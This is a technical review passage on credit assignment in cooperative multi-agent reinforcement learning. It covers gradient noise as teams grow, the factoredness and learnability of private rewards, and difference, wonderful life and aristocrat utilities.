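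A more extreme case is the all-choose-1 reward from the proof by Lowe and colleagues, where the variance and the signal-to-noise ratio both fall as N grows. Leaving out a constant factor, the gradient estimate for each agent has a mean of 0.5^N and a variance of 0.5^N − 0.5^(2N). The ratio is therefore

1/√(2^N − 1)

Between two agents and twenty, the variance falls by a factor of about 200,000, while the ratio falls from 0.58 to 0.001.

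Lowe and colleagues focus on the 0.5^N chance that a one-trial estimate points the right way. This probability shows how rarely the agents learn anything, but it is sensitive to the baseline. If the agents subtract the mean reward of 0.5^N, each failed trial produces a tiny step away from the actions they took. With ten agents, this raises the chance of a step in the right direction from 0.1% to 37.8%, and the chance of a step in the wrong direction from zero to 37.6%. The signal-to-noise ratio stays at 0.031 because the extra steps are almost pure noise.

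The ratio changes during training, so the timing of the measurement matters. In *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, Han and Yang (2026) computed its inverse, the variance divided by the squared length of the true gradient, for a single learner in several control problems. They found that this inverse typically rises as the policy approaches an optimum. In some cases it grows without limit, which can make training unstable.

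Similarly, in the 0/1 example, once every agent chooses 1 with probability 99%, the ratio falls from 0.33 to 0.10 in a team of ten, but only from 0.032 to 0.030 in a team of 1,000. The small team's advantage shrinks from about tenfold to threefold because most of its agents' noise now comes from their own rare choices of 0. Dilution can therefore look milder when measured late in training than at the start.

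Another way to judge a gradient estimate is to repeat it and check whether the results agree. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) takes ten estimates from the same policy and averages the cosine similarity between pairs. The average is 1 if all the estimates point the same way and near 0 if they are mostly noise. Multiplying every reward by a constant changes neither this average nor the signal-to-noise ratio.

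Some evidence suggests that the ratio predicts how well agents learn. Pernot and Retault cite 2008 experiments by Roberts and Tedrake in which it tracked learning performance for a fixed number of evaluations. When two estimates have the same mean, the one with less variance has the higher ratio, so comparing their variances is enough. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* compares pairs of unbiased signals in eight small systems with exact gradients, and the lower-variance signal led to faster learning in 36 of 40 pairs.

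## Training results as teams grow

If the signal-to-noise ratio falls as agents join a team, larger teams should learn more slowly from a global reward. Some training experiments show this slowdown, but in others more than twenty agents learn well from one reward. Team size rarely changes alone in these experiments, so a slowdown can have several causes.

### Gradient noise in a congestion game

Yang and Liu measured policy-gradient variance in a game that lasts one step. Each of N agents assigns one unit of demand to one of N resources. If resource n has capacity c_n and receives x_n units, the global reward is

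G = −Σ_n x_n²/c_n

Crowding onto a small resource therefore lowers the global reward the most. Yang and Liu gave the agents fixed random policies. For each N, they sampled 4,000 joint actions and compared every agent's gradient estimates with the exact gradient, which has a closed form in this game.

The variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. It grew 640-fold while the team grew 300-fold, somewhat faster than proportionally.

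The true gradient also changes with N, because each new agent brings a new resource. An agent with N options gives each a probability of roughly 1/N, so the length of its true gradient shrinks roughly as 1/√N. The noise grows roughly as √N, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls roughly as 1/N. With a fixed number of resources, the ratio would fall as 1/√N. The additional factor of roughly 1/√N comes from the growing number of options, not from teammates' noise.

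### Standard methods in cloud scheduling

Yang and Liu also trained agents in a simulated data centre, where N dispatchers place arriving jobs on N servers of varying efficiency. All dispatchers share a reward that falls as queues and energy use grow. They compared MAPPO and IPPO, two standard versions of PPO, with a method that adds guidance from a mathematical model of a well-balanced system. MAPPO and IPPO both learn from the shared reward and use a learned value function as a baseline. MAPPO's value function can use information about the whole system during training, while IPPO's uses only the agent's own observation.

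With two agents, the three methods did about equally well. The table gives the average rewards over five runs for larger teams. Values closer to zero are better.

| Agents | With guidance | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −10.97 | −21.63 | −23.04 |
| 10 | −9.69 | −29.40 | −28.71 |

The standard methods incurred about twice the guided method's penalty with five agents and three times its penalty with ten, even though they trained for 500 episodes and the guided method trained for only 200.

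Cross-agent noise is only one possible reason for this gap. The guidance also supplies knowledge about good schedules, which would help even if the reward contained no noise. Going from two agents to ten also increases each dispatcher's observation from 22 numbers to 94 and the number of servers it chooses from, from two to ten. The dispatchers share one set of parameters and differ only in their current job and an index number. When interchangeable agents share parameters, the signal-to-noise ratio should hardly fall as N grows.

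All three methods used linear models in this comparison because MAPPO and IPPO had failed with neural networks. Yang and Liu describe about 20 failed runs with two or five agents. With many small updates per episode, the value function became fairly accurate, but the policy settled on a poor, nearly fixed choice within 50 to 70 episodes. With a few large updates, the policy kept exploring, but the value function stayed inaccurate. With an intermediate setting, training oscillated for 1,000 episodes.

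A team of two has only one teammate to add noise, so much of this trouble probably has another source. Yang and Liu partly blame the varied servers, changing arrival rates and mixed workloads. They left MAPPO and IPPO out of their tests with up to 1,500 agents, saying that the two fail to converge at such sizes, but they document failed runs only in small teams. Their results therefore do not show how these standard methods behave in large teams.

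### Shared and individual rewards compared

Testing both a shared and an individual reward at each team size gives better evidence, because a larger map or a longer observation affects both conditions. Li and Li (2026) made this comparison in *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks*, using simulated drones that carry out tasks on a grid and must return to base before their batteries run out. Each drone has its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total reward to expect after each action. In the individual mode, a drone is rewarded for the progress its own action makes on the tasks. In the shared mode, every drone is rewarded for the whole team's progress, as in *Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative Execution in Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024).

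The first comparison kept a 5 × 5 grid and raised the number of drones from two to ten, with as many tasks as drones. Success rates were similar with shared and individual rewards, approaching 100% in both cases. Drones with individual rewards finished in fewer steps, though the difference was clear with six and eight drones and only slight with ten. The shared reward worked better in the larger teams. Li and Li suggest that drones on a crowded grid come across tasks more often, which makes learning easier and offsets the problem of assigning credit.

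The second comparison enlarged the grid from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8 and the team from 10 drones to 26, so that tasks always occupied about 40% of the grid points. With individual rewards, the success rate stayed close to 100%. With the shared reward, it fell sharply, and missions on the largest grids lasted nearly to the 600-step limit.

Dilution is a plausible cause, since the drones with individual rewards coped with the same larger grids and longer inputs. But the two modes differ in other ways:

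- Li and Li tuned the settings on four drones with individual rewards, then used them for both modes.
- The shared reward adds up everyone's progress, so its scale grows with the team. Settings that suit an individual reward may not suit it.
- At the end of a successful mission, the shared mode pays a bonus for the team's average remaining charge, and the individual mode pays one for the drone's own charge.

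The larger grid also makes flights between tasks longer. A drone in the shared mode receives rewards for its teammates' work during these flights, so delay and team size may both have contributed to the collapse.

In *Multi-Agent Craftax*, Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in a survival game where agents gather resources, make tools and fight. They trained teams of increasing size with MAPPO for a billion interactions, with three runs per setting. The average return per agent fell as the team grew under the shared reward, but varied less with team size under individual rewards. Dilution could explain only the extra decline under the shared reward.

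Competition probably explains some of the rest, since agents in larger teams collected less food, drink and stone even with individual rewards. The result also comes from agents that played poorly, as every team scored below 15% of the maximum. Al Omari and colleagues took nearly all their settings from single-agent training, and tuning them for each team size might have narrowed the gap.

### Why the best team may be small

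Radke and colleagues argue that sharing a reward helps small teams but harms large ones. The benefit comes from actions that earn nothing themselves but make a reward available elsewhere. An agent on its own would receive nothing for such an action. In a team of n, if each teammate is away from the rewarding place with probability ζ, the agent receives a share of some reward with probability 1 − ζ^(n−1), which makes the action more attractive.

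The harm comes from credit assignment, which is the subject of their Theorem 2. Its argument from the shrinking variance of the averaged reward fails because rescaling the reward would restore the variance. The proof has a further gap. It treats the averaged reward as a bell curve with variance σ², which has an entropy of

½ log(2πσ²) + ½

and concludes that the entropy goes to zero as σ² does. But this expression passes zero when σ² is about 0.06 and continues towards minus infinity. It also concerns the actions of the whole team, so the proof does not establish that the information about one agent's own action vanishes.

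In the simplest experiment by Radke and colleagues, agents move among four states, and one state gives a reward only after an agent has visited another. A single agent reached 25% of the best possible reward and a team of two reached 67%, with diminishing returns beyond that. Agents in larger teams also came to expect nearly the same reward from every action, which Radke and colleagues interpret as a failure to learn. However, the team reward is an average, so one agent's choice affects it only 1/n as much in a team of n, and even perfectly accurate estimates would move closer together as the team grows. Better evidence of poor learning is that larger teams visited the enabling state too often and the rewarding state too rarely.

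In the game Cleanup, agents pick apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. Average reward was highest with two or four agents. In one run with four agents, two cleaned separate parts of the river and two picked apples. In a run with six, three cleaned, and two of them worked on the same stretch. This duplicated work may reflect poor credit assignment, since the team would have gained if one of the two had picked apples instead. But the river and orchard stayed the same size, so average reward might fall in larger teams even if everyone played well. In Neural MMO, a foraging game, teams of two to four did best, and members of larger teams got in one another's way.

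Crowding is not a factor in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. An agent that cooperates loses 1 unit of reward and its partner gains 5. Agents with one teammate learned to cooperate, while agents in teams of 30 earned about 2 each, the same as random play and half of what they would earn if everyone cooperated. This result is more consistent with dilution than the foraging results are. However, 97% of an agent's partners came from outside its team, so the reward was not global and cooperation mostly benefited agents outside the team.

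### Large teams that learn from a global reward

*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu et al., 2021) tested MAPPO and IPPO on battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, and all agents receive the same reward. The table gives median win rates over six runs in battles between groups of marines for MAPPO, IPPO and QMIX, a value-decomposition method.

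| Agents against enemies | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 against 6 | 89.1% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
| 8 against 9 | 96.9% | 96.9% | 92.2% |
| 10 against 11 | 96.9% | 93.0% | 95.3% |
| 27 against 30 | 93.8% | 69.5% | 39.1% |

MAPPO did at least as well with 27 agents as with five. IPPO and QMIX did worse in the largest battle, but the number of agents cannot be the only reason. In an even battle with 25 agents on each side, MAPPO and IPPO both had a median win rate of 100%, and QMIX had 85.9%.

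These results still influence how researchers train teams. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites them to support training a team of language models on one collective signal, with no individual credit. The reward in *s³* (2026), another method for language models, depends on whether at least one agent finds the right answer, so adding agents does not automatically raise it.

Shared parameters most likely explain MAPPO's success. The agents in these battles all use one policy network, so their learning signals add up. When Yu and colleagues gave each agent its own network, MAPPO's win rate fell from 96.9% to 78.4% in the 10-against-11 battle and from 89.1% to 44.4% in the 5-against-6 battle. On a harder map called MMM2, it fell from 90.6% to 13.0%.

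These drops do not measure dilution. A separate network learns only from its own agent's experience instead of from every agent's, as a shared network does, and that disadvantage would remain if every agent had an individual reward. The drop was also larger with five agents than with ten. Yu and colleagues report no runs with separate networks for 25 or 27 agents, which would be the most informative.

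Another possible explanation is that only a few agents affect the reward at any moment. Deaths during a battle do little to shrink a team of 27, because on most maps an agent is dead only about 20% of the time. The card game Hanabi is a clearer case, because only one player acts at a time. IPPO's average score still fell from 24.00 with two players to 20.75 with five, out of a possible 25. MAPPO's score fell only from 23.89 to 23.04. MAPPO's value function took as input each player's own cards, which are hidden from that player, so a better baseline may have removed some of the noise.

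Frequent rewards may help too. In simulated football, Yu and colleagues gave every player the sum of all players' individual rewards for progress, and MAPPO outperformed QMIX in all six scenarios. The standard StarCraft reward also includes points for damage and kills, not only for winning. Such rewards shorten the delay between an action and its reward, but a sum of everyone's progress still includes the noise from every agent. All the football tests used the summed reward, so they don't measure how much it helped.

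The StarCraft battles may also be unusually predictable. *SMACv2* (2022) tested MAPPO and QMIX on some of these maps with agents whose only inputs were the current time step and their own identity number. It concluded that the original benchmark has too little randomness to require complex reactions to events. Once teammates settle into a fixed routine, they add little noise to one another's rewards, regardless of team size.

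### Separating dilution from other effects of team size

Exploration usually increases with team size. Li and Li evaluated their drones while each still acted at random 15% of the time, so the probability that at least one drone acts at random in any one step is 80% in a team of ten and 98.5% in a team of 26. These random actions add noise to a shared reward, but they can also directly cause a mission to fail, so a low success rate does not necessarily mean that the drones have learned little.

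Longer inputs can also hurt training. Yu and colleagues gave MAPPO's value function the concatenated observations of all agents. This worked poorly, particularly on maps with many agents, although the reward was the same as in their successful runs.

The difficulty of the task can change as well. In Yang and Liu's data centre, random dispatching scored −50.82 with ten servers and −29.01 with 1,500. Part of this improvement comes from a rule change, because with 50 or more servers an agent picks only a cluster and the simulator selects the server within it. A learning method's raw scores at the two sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

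Batch size matters because a larger team may need more data for each update. Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO performed poorly when the batch was below a critical size, and that increasing it beyond that size could waste data. If noise grows with the number of agents, a batch that is large enough for five agents may be too small for fifty. An experiment with a fixed batch size could then show the larger team failing to learn, even though it would have learned more slowly with a larger batch. Tuning the batch size for each team size and counting the total data used would distinguish slower learning from failure.

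A cleaner test would keep the number of agents fixed and change only how many of them each reward includes. For example, 100 agents could work on separate tasks in the same environment, each with its own network. Each agent's reward would be its own contribution plus those of k others, with k varying from 0 to 99. The best policy, the observations and the available actions would be the same for every k. Based on the two-action example, the number of trials needed should grow in proportion to k. The drone and Craftax experiments compare only the two extremes, an agent's own reward and the whole team's.

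A further control would replace the teammates' contributions with totals recorded at the same stage of training in unrelated runs. These totals would vary about as much as the real ones but would not depend on the agent's actions. If agents learned equally slowly with the recorded totals, noise alone could explain the slowdown. If they learned faster, some of the slowdown would come from teammates reacting to one another as they learn.

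## Factoredness and learnability

Le and Ta call the choice between a shared and an individual reward the "reward dilemma". In both of their tests on the foraging game, agents that learned from the global reward converged. They argue that agents in large groups can learn faster from local rewards but may coordinate poorly.

Collective-intelligence research describes the two sides of the dilemma with two properties of an agent's private reward. Factoredness is how well the private reward agrees with the global reward G, and learnability is how clearly the private reward reflects the agent's own action.

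### What makes a reward factored

Wolpert and colleagues define factoredness by changing one agent's action and holding all the others fixed. A private reward g_i is factored if, for any two actions a_i and a_i′ and any actions a_-i of the others,

g_i(a_i, a_-i) ≥ g_i(a_i′, a_-i) exactly when G(a_i, a_-i) ≥ G(a_i′, a_-i)

Factoredness requires agent i's private reward and the global reward to rank agent i's options in the same order, but the amounts can differ. The definition ignores how a change in agent i's choice affects the other agents' private rewards.

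An equal share of a local resource can fail this test. In the bar simulation by Wolpert and colleagues, a night with x visitors adds x·e^(−x/6) to G, up to a constant. This contribution peaks at 2.21 with six visitors, or 0.37 per visitor. Suppose each visitor's private reward is an equal share of the night's contribution, and a seventh agent switches from a night so crowded that it adds almost nothing. The newcomer's reward rises from nearly zero to 0.31, but the six others lose 0.34 between them, so the night's contribution to G falls to 2.18.

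These equal shares add up to exactly G, so any change that benefits every agent must also raise G. Wolpert and colleagues point out that this condition is too weak, because a system can satisfy it and still end in a tragedy of the commons. Laws sometimes correct such conflicts. For example, the threat of prosecution for insider trading brings a trader's payoff closer to the interests of the economy (Tumer and Agogino, 2002, *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*).

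G is factored, and so are many other rewards. Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, proved that a private reward is factored exactly when, for any fixed actions a_-i of the other agents, it is a strictly increasing function of G. The function can differ for each a_-i. A designer can therefore subtract from G anything that depends only on the other agents' actions without losing factoredness, which is the idea behind difference utilities.

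Every factored reward shares a limitation of G itself. As Wolpert notes, the equilibria are local maxima of G only along each agent's own axis, so no agent can raise G by changing its action alone, but several agents might raise it by changing together. Suppose two agents produce G = 10 if both choose A, G = 11 if both choose B, and G = 0 otherwise. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, although they would do better by switching to B together.

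### Learnability and opacity

Learnability compares how sensitive a private reward is to agent i's action with how sensitive it is to everyone else's:

λ_i = ‖∂g_i/∂a_i‖ / ‖∂g_i/∂a_-i‖

The bars denote the length of a vector. If each action is a single number, the vector in the denominator has one entry for each of the N − 1 other agents, and its length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

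When G is the sum of the agents' actions, changing any action by a small amount changes G by the same amount. Every derivative is then 1, and the learnability of G is

1 / √(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = 1/√(N − 1)

This equals the signal-to-noise ratio of the policy gradient in the 0/1 example.

If agent i's private reward is only its own term, a_i, the denominator of learnability is zero, so learnability is infinite. This reward is also factored, because any change in a_i changes G by the same amount. A purely additive problem therefore has an ideal private reward if the designer can measure each agent's term.

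| Private reward | Factored? | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| The global reward G | Yes | Low in large groups; 1/√(N − 1) when G is a plain sum |
| An equal share of a night's contribution | No | Usually higher than for G, because only attendance on the agent's own night matters |
| The agent's own term, when G is a sum | Yes | Infinite |

Learnability in this form measures how much the other agents could affect the reward, which may be more than they actually do. If all of agent i's teammates repeat the same actions, they add no noise, but the learnability of G is still 1/√(N − 1).

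Wolpert and Tumer's opacity is an inverse measure of learnability. It uses the ratio of the change in the reward when the other agents' actions are replaced by alternatives to the change when agent i's own action is replaced. This ratio is averaged, with weights based on how the agents are likely to behave. Low opacity means that the reward gives agent i a clear signal about its own action. If its teammates never vary their actions, the opacity of the global reward G is zero.

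Neither factoredness nor learnability accounts for noise from outside the group. A reward that depends only on agent i has infinite learnability even if its signal is so small that sensor errors hide it. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* therefore adds that higher learnability makes learning easier so long as it does not come from a weaker signal.

### Intelligence and the central equation

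Wolpert and Tumer connect both properties to the final value of G through a percentile they call "intelligence". An agent's intelligence with respect to a reward is the fraction of its possible actions that would have done no better than the one it took, with the others' actions held fixed. If an agent has ten actions and the one it chose does at least as well as six of the ten, including itself, its intelligence is 0.6. When every agent has an intelligence of 1 with respect to its private reward, the system is at an equilibrium.

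Intelligence depends only on how a reward ranks the actions, so it can be used to compare rewards on different scales. It can also show whether agents are learning. In *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, Wolpert and Lawson (2001) simulated 50 agents with three actions each. The best action has an intelligence of 1 and the worst 0.33, so agents that choose at random average 0.67. Agents that learned from the global reward G did no better than random choice, while agents with a difference utility scored much higher.

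The central equation breaks the probability of each value of G into three parts. The symbol s stands for the designer's choices, including the private rewards. ε_g lists every agent's intelligence with respect to its private reward, and ε_G lists every agent's intelligence with respect to G:

P(G | s) = ∫ P(G | ε_G, s) [ ∫ P(ε_G | ε_g, s) P(ε_g | s) dε_g ] dε_G

Each part covers a different way for the system to fail:

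- P(ε_g | s) describes how well the agents choose by the standard of their private rewards. Learnability serves this term.
- P(ε_G | ε_g, s) describes whether actions that rank high by the private rewards also rank high by G. Factoredness serves this term and makes ε_G equal to ε_g in every case.
- P(G | ε_G, s) describes how high G is when the agents' actions rank high by G. The term is poor if the system tends to settle at an inferior local maximum, such as both agents choosing A. Neither property addresses this, but search methods such as simulated annealing do.

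Wolpert associates these terms with machine learning, economics and search, respectively. The equation follows from the rules of probability, so it holds for any system and makes no prediction by itself. It helps show where a reward falls short. With g_i = G, the weak term in a large group is P(ε_g | s).

Opacity is linked to P(ε_g | s) through a bound on an agent's expected intelligence, which is at most 1 − K, where K is no larger than the expected opacity. Low opacity therefore guarantees a ceiling near 1, though a poor learning algorithm can leave the agent well below it. Wolpert and Tumer say that the bound is usually tight in practice. The guarantee becomes uninformative once expected opacity exceeds 1, which soon happens for G as the team grows.

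### Why a reward rarely has both in full

Tumer and Agogino state that a system cannot, in general, be factored and also have infinite learnability for all its agents. Suppose two rovers each choose between sites A and B, and G is 1 if they visit different sites and 0 otherwise. The better site for the first rover is whichever one the second doesn't choose. A factored reward for the first rover must rank the sites the same way G does, so it must depend on the second rover's choice. A reward with infinite learnability depends only on the first rover's choice, so it always ranks the sites in the same order.

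The conflict disappears if G ranks each agent's actions in the same order whatever the others do. A plain sum has this property, and so does the square of the sum when each agent chooses 0 or 1. In both cases, a reward given to an agent for choosing 1 is factored and has infinite learnability.

Some problems do not need strict factoredness. Suppose G is 1 only when every agent chooses 1, so that choosing 1 is never worse than choosing 0. If a teammate has chosen 0, agent i's choice does not affect G, and a strictly factored reward must be the same for both choices. Rewarding each agent for choosing 1 is therefore not strictly factored, although it leads directly to the best outcome and avoids the exponentially long wait for a first success.

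In most large systems, factoredness and learnability conflict only partially. A factored reward for agent i must depend on the agents whose actions change the ranking of i's options, but it need not depend on the others. If each rover in a fleet of a thousand can interfere with only three others, its reward needs to depend only on the actions of that rover and those three.

### Measuring partial factoredness

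Under the yes-or-no definition, a reward that fails once in a thousand cases counts the same as one that fails half the time. Wolpert suggested several graded alternatives. One is the probability that a random change in a single agent's action moves G and g_i in the same direction. Another is the average amount by which agents' intelligence with respect to G exceeds their intelligence with respect to their private rewards. This average is zero for a factored system, and when it is positive, Wolpert calls the system "super-factored".

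Agogino and Tumer (2008), in *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments*, used graded measurements to choose rewards before training. The degree of factoredness comes from pairs of situations, z and z′, that differ only in agent i's part:

F_i = (number of pairs with [g_i(z) − g_i(z′)] × [G(z) − G(z′)] > 0) / (number of pairs)

The product is positive when both rewards rise or both fall. A system with many agents has too many pairs to check, so a designer estimates F_i from a sample. Estimating learnability for the same situations lets the designer compare how candidate rewards trade off factoredness and learnability without training any agents.

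Agogino and Tumer tested their method on teams of simulated rovers that did not always move as intended. In the harder of two tasks, where the environment changed over time, the method selected good rewards about a hundred times faster than full simulations did. It also helped them design new rewards for rovers that could observe only part of their surroundings.

The percentage needs careful reading:

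- A reward unrelated to G scores about 50% if there are no ties, so a score of 90% is less impressive than it looks.
- Under the formula above, ties count as failures. Where an agent's action often makes no difference, even G scores below 100%. Counting ties as successes would fix this, but a constant reward, which teaches nothing, would then score 100%.
- F_i records how often a reward points the wrong way and ignores how much damage results. A reward that is right in 90% of cases could still be harmful if the other 10% are the costly ones.

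### Giving up some factoredness for a clearer signal

Under the central equation, a reward that is not factored can do better than one that is, if it improves P(ε_g | s) by more than it reduces P(ε_G | ε_g, s). Wolpert and Lawson found such a case with 50 agents that each picked one of two starting positions. A linear rule turned these positions into a final state, and G scored that state. Each agent's reward was a difference utility, G minus an estimate of what G would have been without its action, but the agent could observe only 75% of the final state.

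One experiment compared two ways of handling the hidden 25%. In the factored version, each agent's reward was the full value of G minus an estimate based on the visible part, so the other agents' effects on the hidden part stayed in the reward as noise. In the other version, both terms used only the visible part, which removed that noise but also the agent's own effect on the hidden part. This reward was only about 90% factored, yet it consistently produced a higher G than the factored version. Agents using either version clearly outperformed agents that learned from G itself.

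A harder task, in which the 50 agents adjusted numbers up or down to climb a complicated surface, showed the limits of this approach. With 75% of the state visible, the non-factored reward was again one of the best two of the six tested, along with a factored reward based on full observation. With only 25% visible, the non-factored version beat its factored counterpart on a surface with as many upward slopes as downward ones. On a surface that sloped mostly downward, it did worst of all six, below even G.

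These experiments therefore support giving up a little factoredness when no factored reward with a clear signal is available, but not ignoring factoredness. How much could be given up before the trade stopped helping depended on the task and on how much the agents could see.

Which reward works better also depends on the size of the team and the length of training. In the two-action example, suppose a meter measures each agent's own contribution without noise but swaps the two actions for one agent in ten. After two trials, 90% of the agents that learn from the meter choose correctly, and more trials don't raise that share. Agents that learn from G take about 15 trials to reach 90% in a team of ten and about 1,640 in a team of 1,000, but they keep improving afterwards. The meter is therefore better for a large team with little time to train, and G is better for a small team or a long training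 run.

A designer can also start with a clear reward and move to a factored one later, much as OpenAI Five's designers did with team spirit.

Later work has sometimes concentrated on factoredness alone. *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Van Stralen and colleagues, 2022) says that QMIX and several related methods achieve high factoredness but do not explicitly consider learnability. Its method learns which features of an agent's observations reflect that agent's contribution, and adjusts this choice to increase an estimate of learnability. The paper reports better performance and faster training than existing methods in several environments, including StarCraft battles. The method also changes how agents estimate values and rewards, so we cannot credit the improvement to learnability alone.

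## Difference utilities and the aristocrat utility

Much of what the other agents do affects the global reward G equally, whatever agent i chooses. A designer can therefore remove most of the noise they cause by subtracting from G a term that depends only on their actions.

### Subtracting what the agent cannot change

A difference utility has the form

g_i(a_i, a_-i) = G(a_i, a_-i) − h(a_-i)

where h can be any function of the others' actions. If agent i changes its action from a_i′ to a_i while the others keep theirs, its private reward changes by

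[G(a_i, a_-i) − h(a_-i)] − [G(a_i′, a_-i) − h(a_-i)]
= G(a_i, a_-i) − G(a_i′, a_-i)

The private reward therefore changes in the same direction as G, so it is factored. It also changes by the same amount, which matters to a learner that compares averages. Suppose one action always gives G = 2, and another gives 0 or 3 with equal probability, depending on a teammate. The first action has the higher average G, 2 against 1.5. The cube of G is also a factored reward, but its averages are 8 and 13.5, so an agent learning from it would choose the second action.

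*Distributed Constrained Optimization with Semicoordinate Transformations* (Macready and Wolpert, 2008) shows that difference utilities are the only private rewards guaranteed to avoid this bias whatever the other agents do. Under any other reward, the difference in reward between two of agent i's actions has the wrong size for at least one combination of teammates' actions, and the comparison would be biased if the teammates kept to that combination. Among difference utilities, the choice of h affects only the variance. A designer can also multiply the reward by a positive constant to suit the learner's settings, as *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* does.

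### Wonderful life utility

The simplest useful choice of h is the value that G would have if agent i had taken some fixed action c_i:

WLU_i(a) = G(a_i, a_-i) − G(c_i, a_-i)

Wolpert and Tumer call replacing a_i with c_i "clamping". If c_i is a null action, equivalent to removing the agent, the reward is the difference the agent's presence makes to G. This reward is called the wonderful life utility, after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, whose hero sees what his town would be like if he had never been born.

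Suppose a place with x people contributes x·e^(−x/6) to G, as a night does in the bar simulation. Agent i can join six other people at place A, join four at place B, or stay away.

| Choice | Change in G (wonderful life utility, null action) | Equal share of the place's value |
|---|---|---|
| Join A | 2.18 − 2.21 = −0.03 | +0.31 |
| Join B | 2.17 − 2.05 = +0.12 | +0.43 |
| Stay away | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards favour B. But an agent that receives an equal share also gains by joining A instead of staying away, even though this lowers G.

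The equal share can also rank A and B wrongly in larger crowds. With 20 others at A and 10 at B, joining A lowers G by 0.08 and joining B lowers it by 0.13, because A is already so crowded that one more person does little harm. The equal share is 0.03 at A and 0.16 at B, so it favours B, the more harmful choice. This affects the bar simulation, where the best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. Equal shares draw agents away from the seventh night, whereas the wonderful life utility gives them a reason to stay.

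The fixed action does not have to be absence. The bar simulation represents an action as seven numbers, with a 1 for the chosen night and 0 for the rest. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, compare three clamps:

- Seven zeros mean that the agent stays at home. To compute its reward, it needs to know only the attendance on the night it chose, because the terms for all the other nights cancel.
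- Seven ones mean that it attends every night. It then needs the attendance on the six nights it did not choose.
- Seven values of 1/7 mean that it attends a seventh of each night, which is the average action if it chooses evenly. It then needs the attendance on all seven nights.

No agent in this game can take any of these actions, since each must pick exactly one night. The clamped actions are used only to calculate the reward, which is factored under all three.

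### Why the clamped history need not be possible

In a task with many steps, agent i's first action can influence what the others do later. Working out what would have happened without the agent would require a model of the whole system. Wolpert and colleagues avoid needing such a model by clamping part of a recorded history, which means overwriting it with fixed values. They clamp the agent's whole effect set, defined as everything in the history that the agent's initial state can influence, including other agents' later states. The designer then applies the formula for G to the edited history.

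The edited history may be one the system could never produce. The reward is still factored, because the overwriting removes everything agent i could have changed, so the subtracted term cannot depend on agent i's choice. The designer needs the recorded history, the formula for G and a good estimate of the effect set, but does not need a model of how the agents respond to one another.

An estimate that is too small can make the reward unfactored. Suppose one rover picks up a rock sample, and a second rover therefore drives elsewhere. If the designer erases only the first rover's path, the second rover's detour stays in the edited history. The detour depends on what the first rover did, so the subtracted term does too. An estimate that is too large keeps the reward factored but removes less noise. In the extreme case, clamping everything leaves G minus a constant, which is as noisy as G.

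In the bar simulation, Wolpert and colleagues clamped only the agent's own picks and ignored its influence on the others' later picks. They expected the resulting utility to be close enough to factored, because the agents affect one another only through small changes in their rewards.

### How much clearer the signal becomes

Wolpert and colleagues stated a theorem in 1999 that compares the learnability of the wonderful life utility with that of G. If G^c is the value of G with agent i clamped, the ratio is

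λ_i(WLU) / λ_i(G) = ‖∂G/∂a_-i‖ / ‖∂G/∂a_-i − ∂G^c/∂a_-i‖

*Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* points out that the numerator of learnability, the reward's sensitivity to the agent's own action, is identical for the two rewards. The clamped term does not depend on a_i, so subtracting it does not change this sensitivity. The gain in learnability comes entirely from the denominator, which shrinks when the other agents affect G in much the same way with or without agent i.

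This is often the case in large systems. Wolpert and Tumer give the example of a typical resident of Peoria, Illinois, whose behaviour has essentially no bearing on how the actions of somebody in Los Angeles affect US GDP. Subtracting the clamped GDP therefore removes nearly all of the Los Angeles resident's influence from the Peoria resident's reward. More generally, if G is the sum of a part that agent i can affect and a part that it cannot, the second part cancels.

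Wolpert and Tumer also calculate the ratio for 168 agents spread evenly over the seven nights of the bar simulation, with absence as the clamped action. They report a gain of about 11, but their formula gives about 23 with the values they list. A factor of √7, or 2.6, comes from cancelling the six nights that the agent did not attend. The remaining factor of 8.6 comes from the night it did attend, when the 23 other agents have almost the same effect on G whether or not it joins them.

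The gain disappears if the other agents' actions affect G only when agent i acts correctly. Suppose G is 1 when every agent chooses 1, and 0 otherwise. Clamping agent i to 0 makes G^c zero in every trial, so the wonderful life utility equals G and the ratio is 1. The agents then take as long to reach their first success as they would with G.

### Aristocrat utility

Wonderful life utility compares the agent's action with one fixed alternative. Aristocrat utility compares it with the average over all the actions that the agent might have taken:

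AU_i(a) = G(a_i, a_-i) − Σ_{a_i′} p_i(a_i′) G(a_i′, a_-i)

Here p_i(a_i′) is the probability that agent i takes action a_i′. The sum covers every action agent i could have taken, so it does not depend on the action the agent took. The reward is therefore a difference utility.

In the congestion example, G is 4.23 if agent i joins A and 4.38 if it joins B. If the agent is equally likely to choose either, the average G is 4.31, and the aristocrat utility is −0.07 for A and +0.07 for B.

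Wolpert and Tumer derive aristocrat utility as the difference utility with the lowest expected opacity, under what they call "usually benign approximations". Opacity is an average of ratios, so it is hard to minimize exactly. The reason for subtracting an average is easier to see with variances.

Suppose agent i tries two actions equally often, and let Δ be the difference in G between them for a given set of teammates' actions. If h is the midpoint of the two values of G, the agent's rewards are +Δ/2 and −Δ/2, and their variances add up to Var(Δ)/2. Any other h equals the midpoint plus some function r(a_-i), which raises the total to

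Var(Δ)/2 + 2Var(r)

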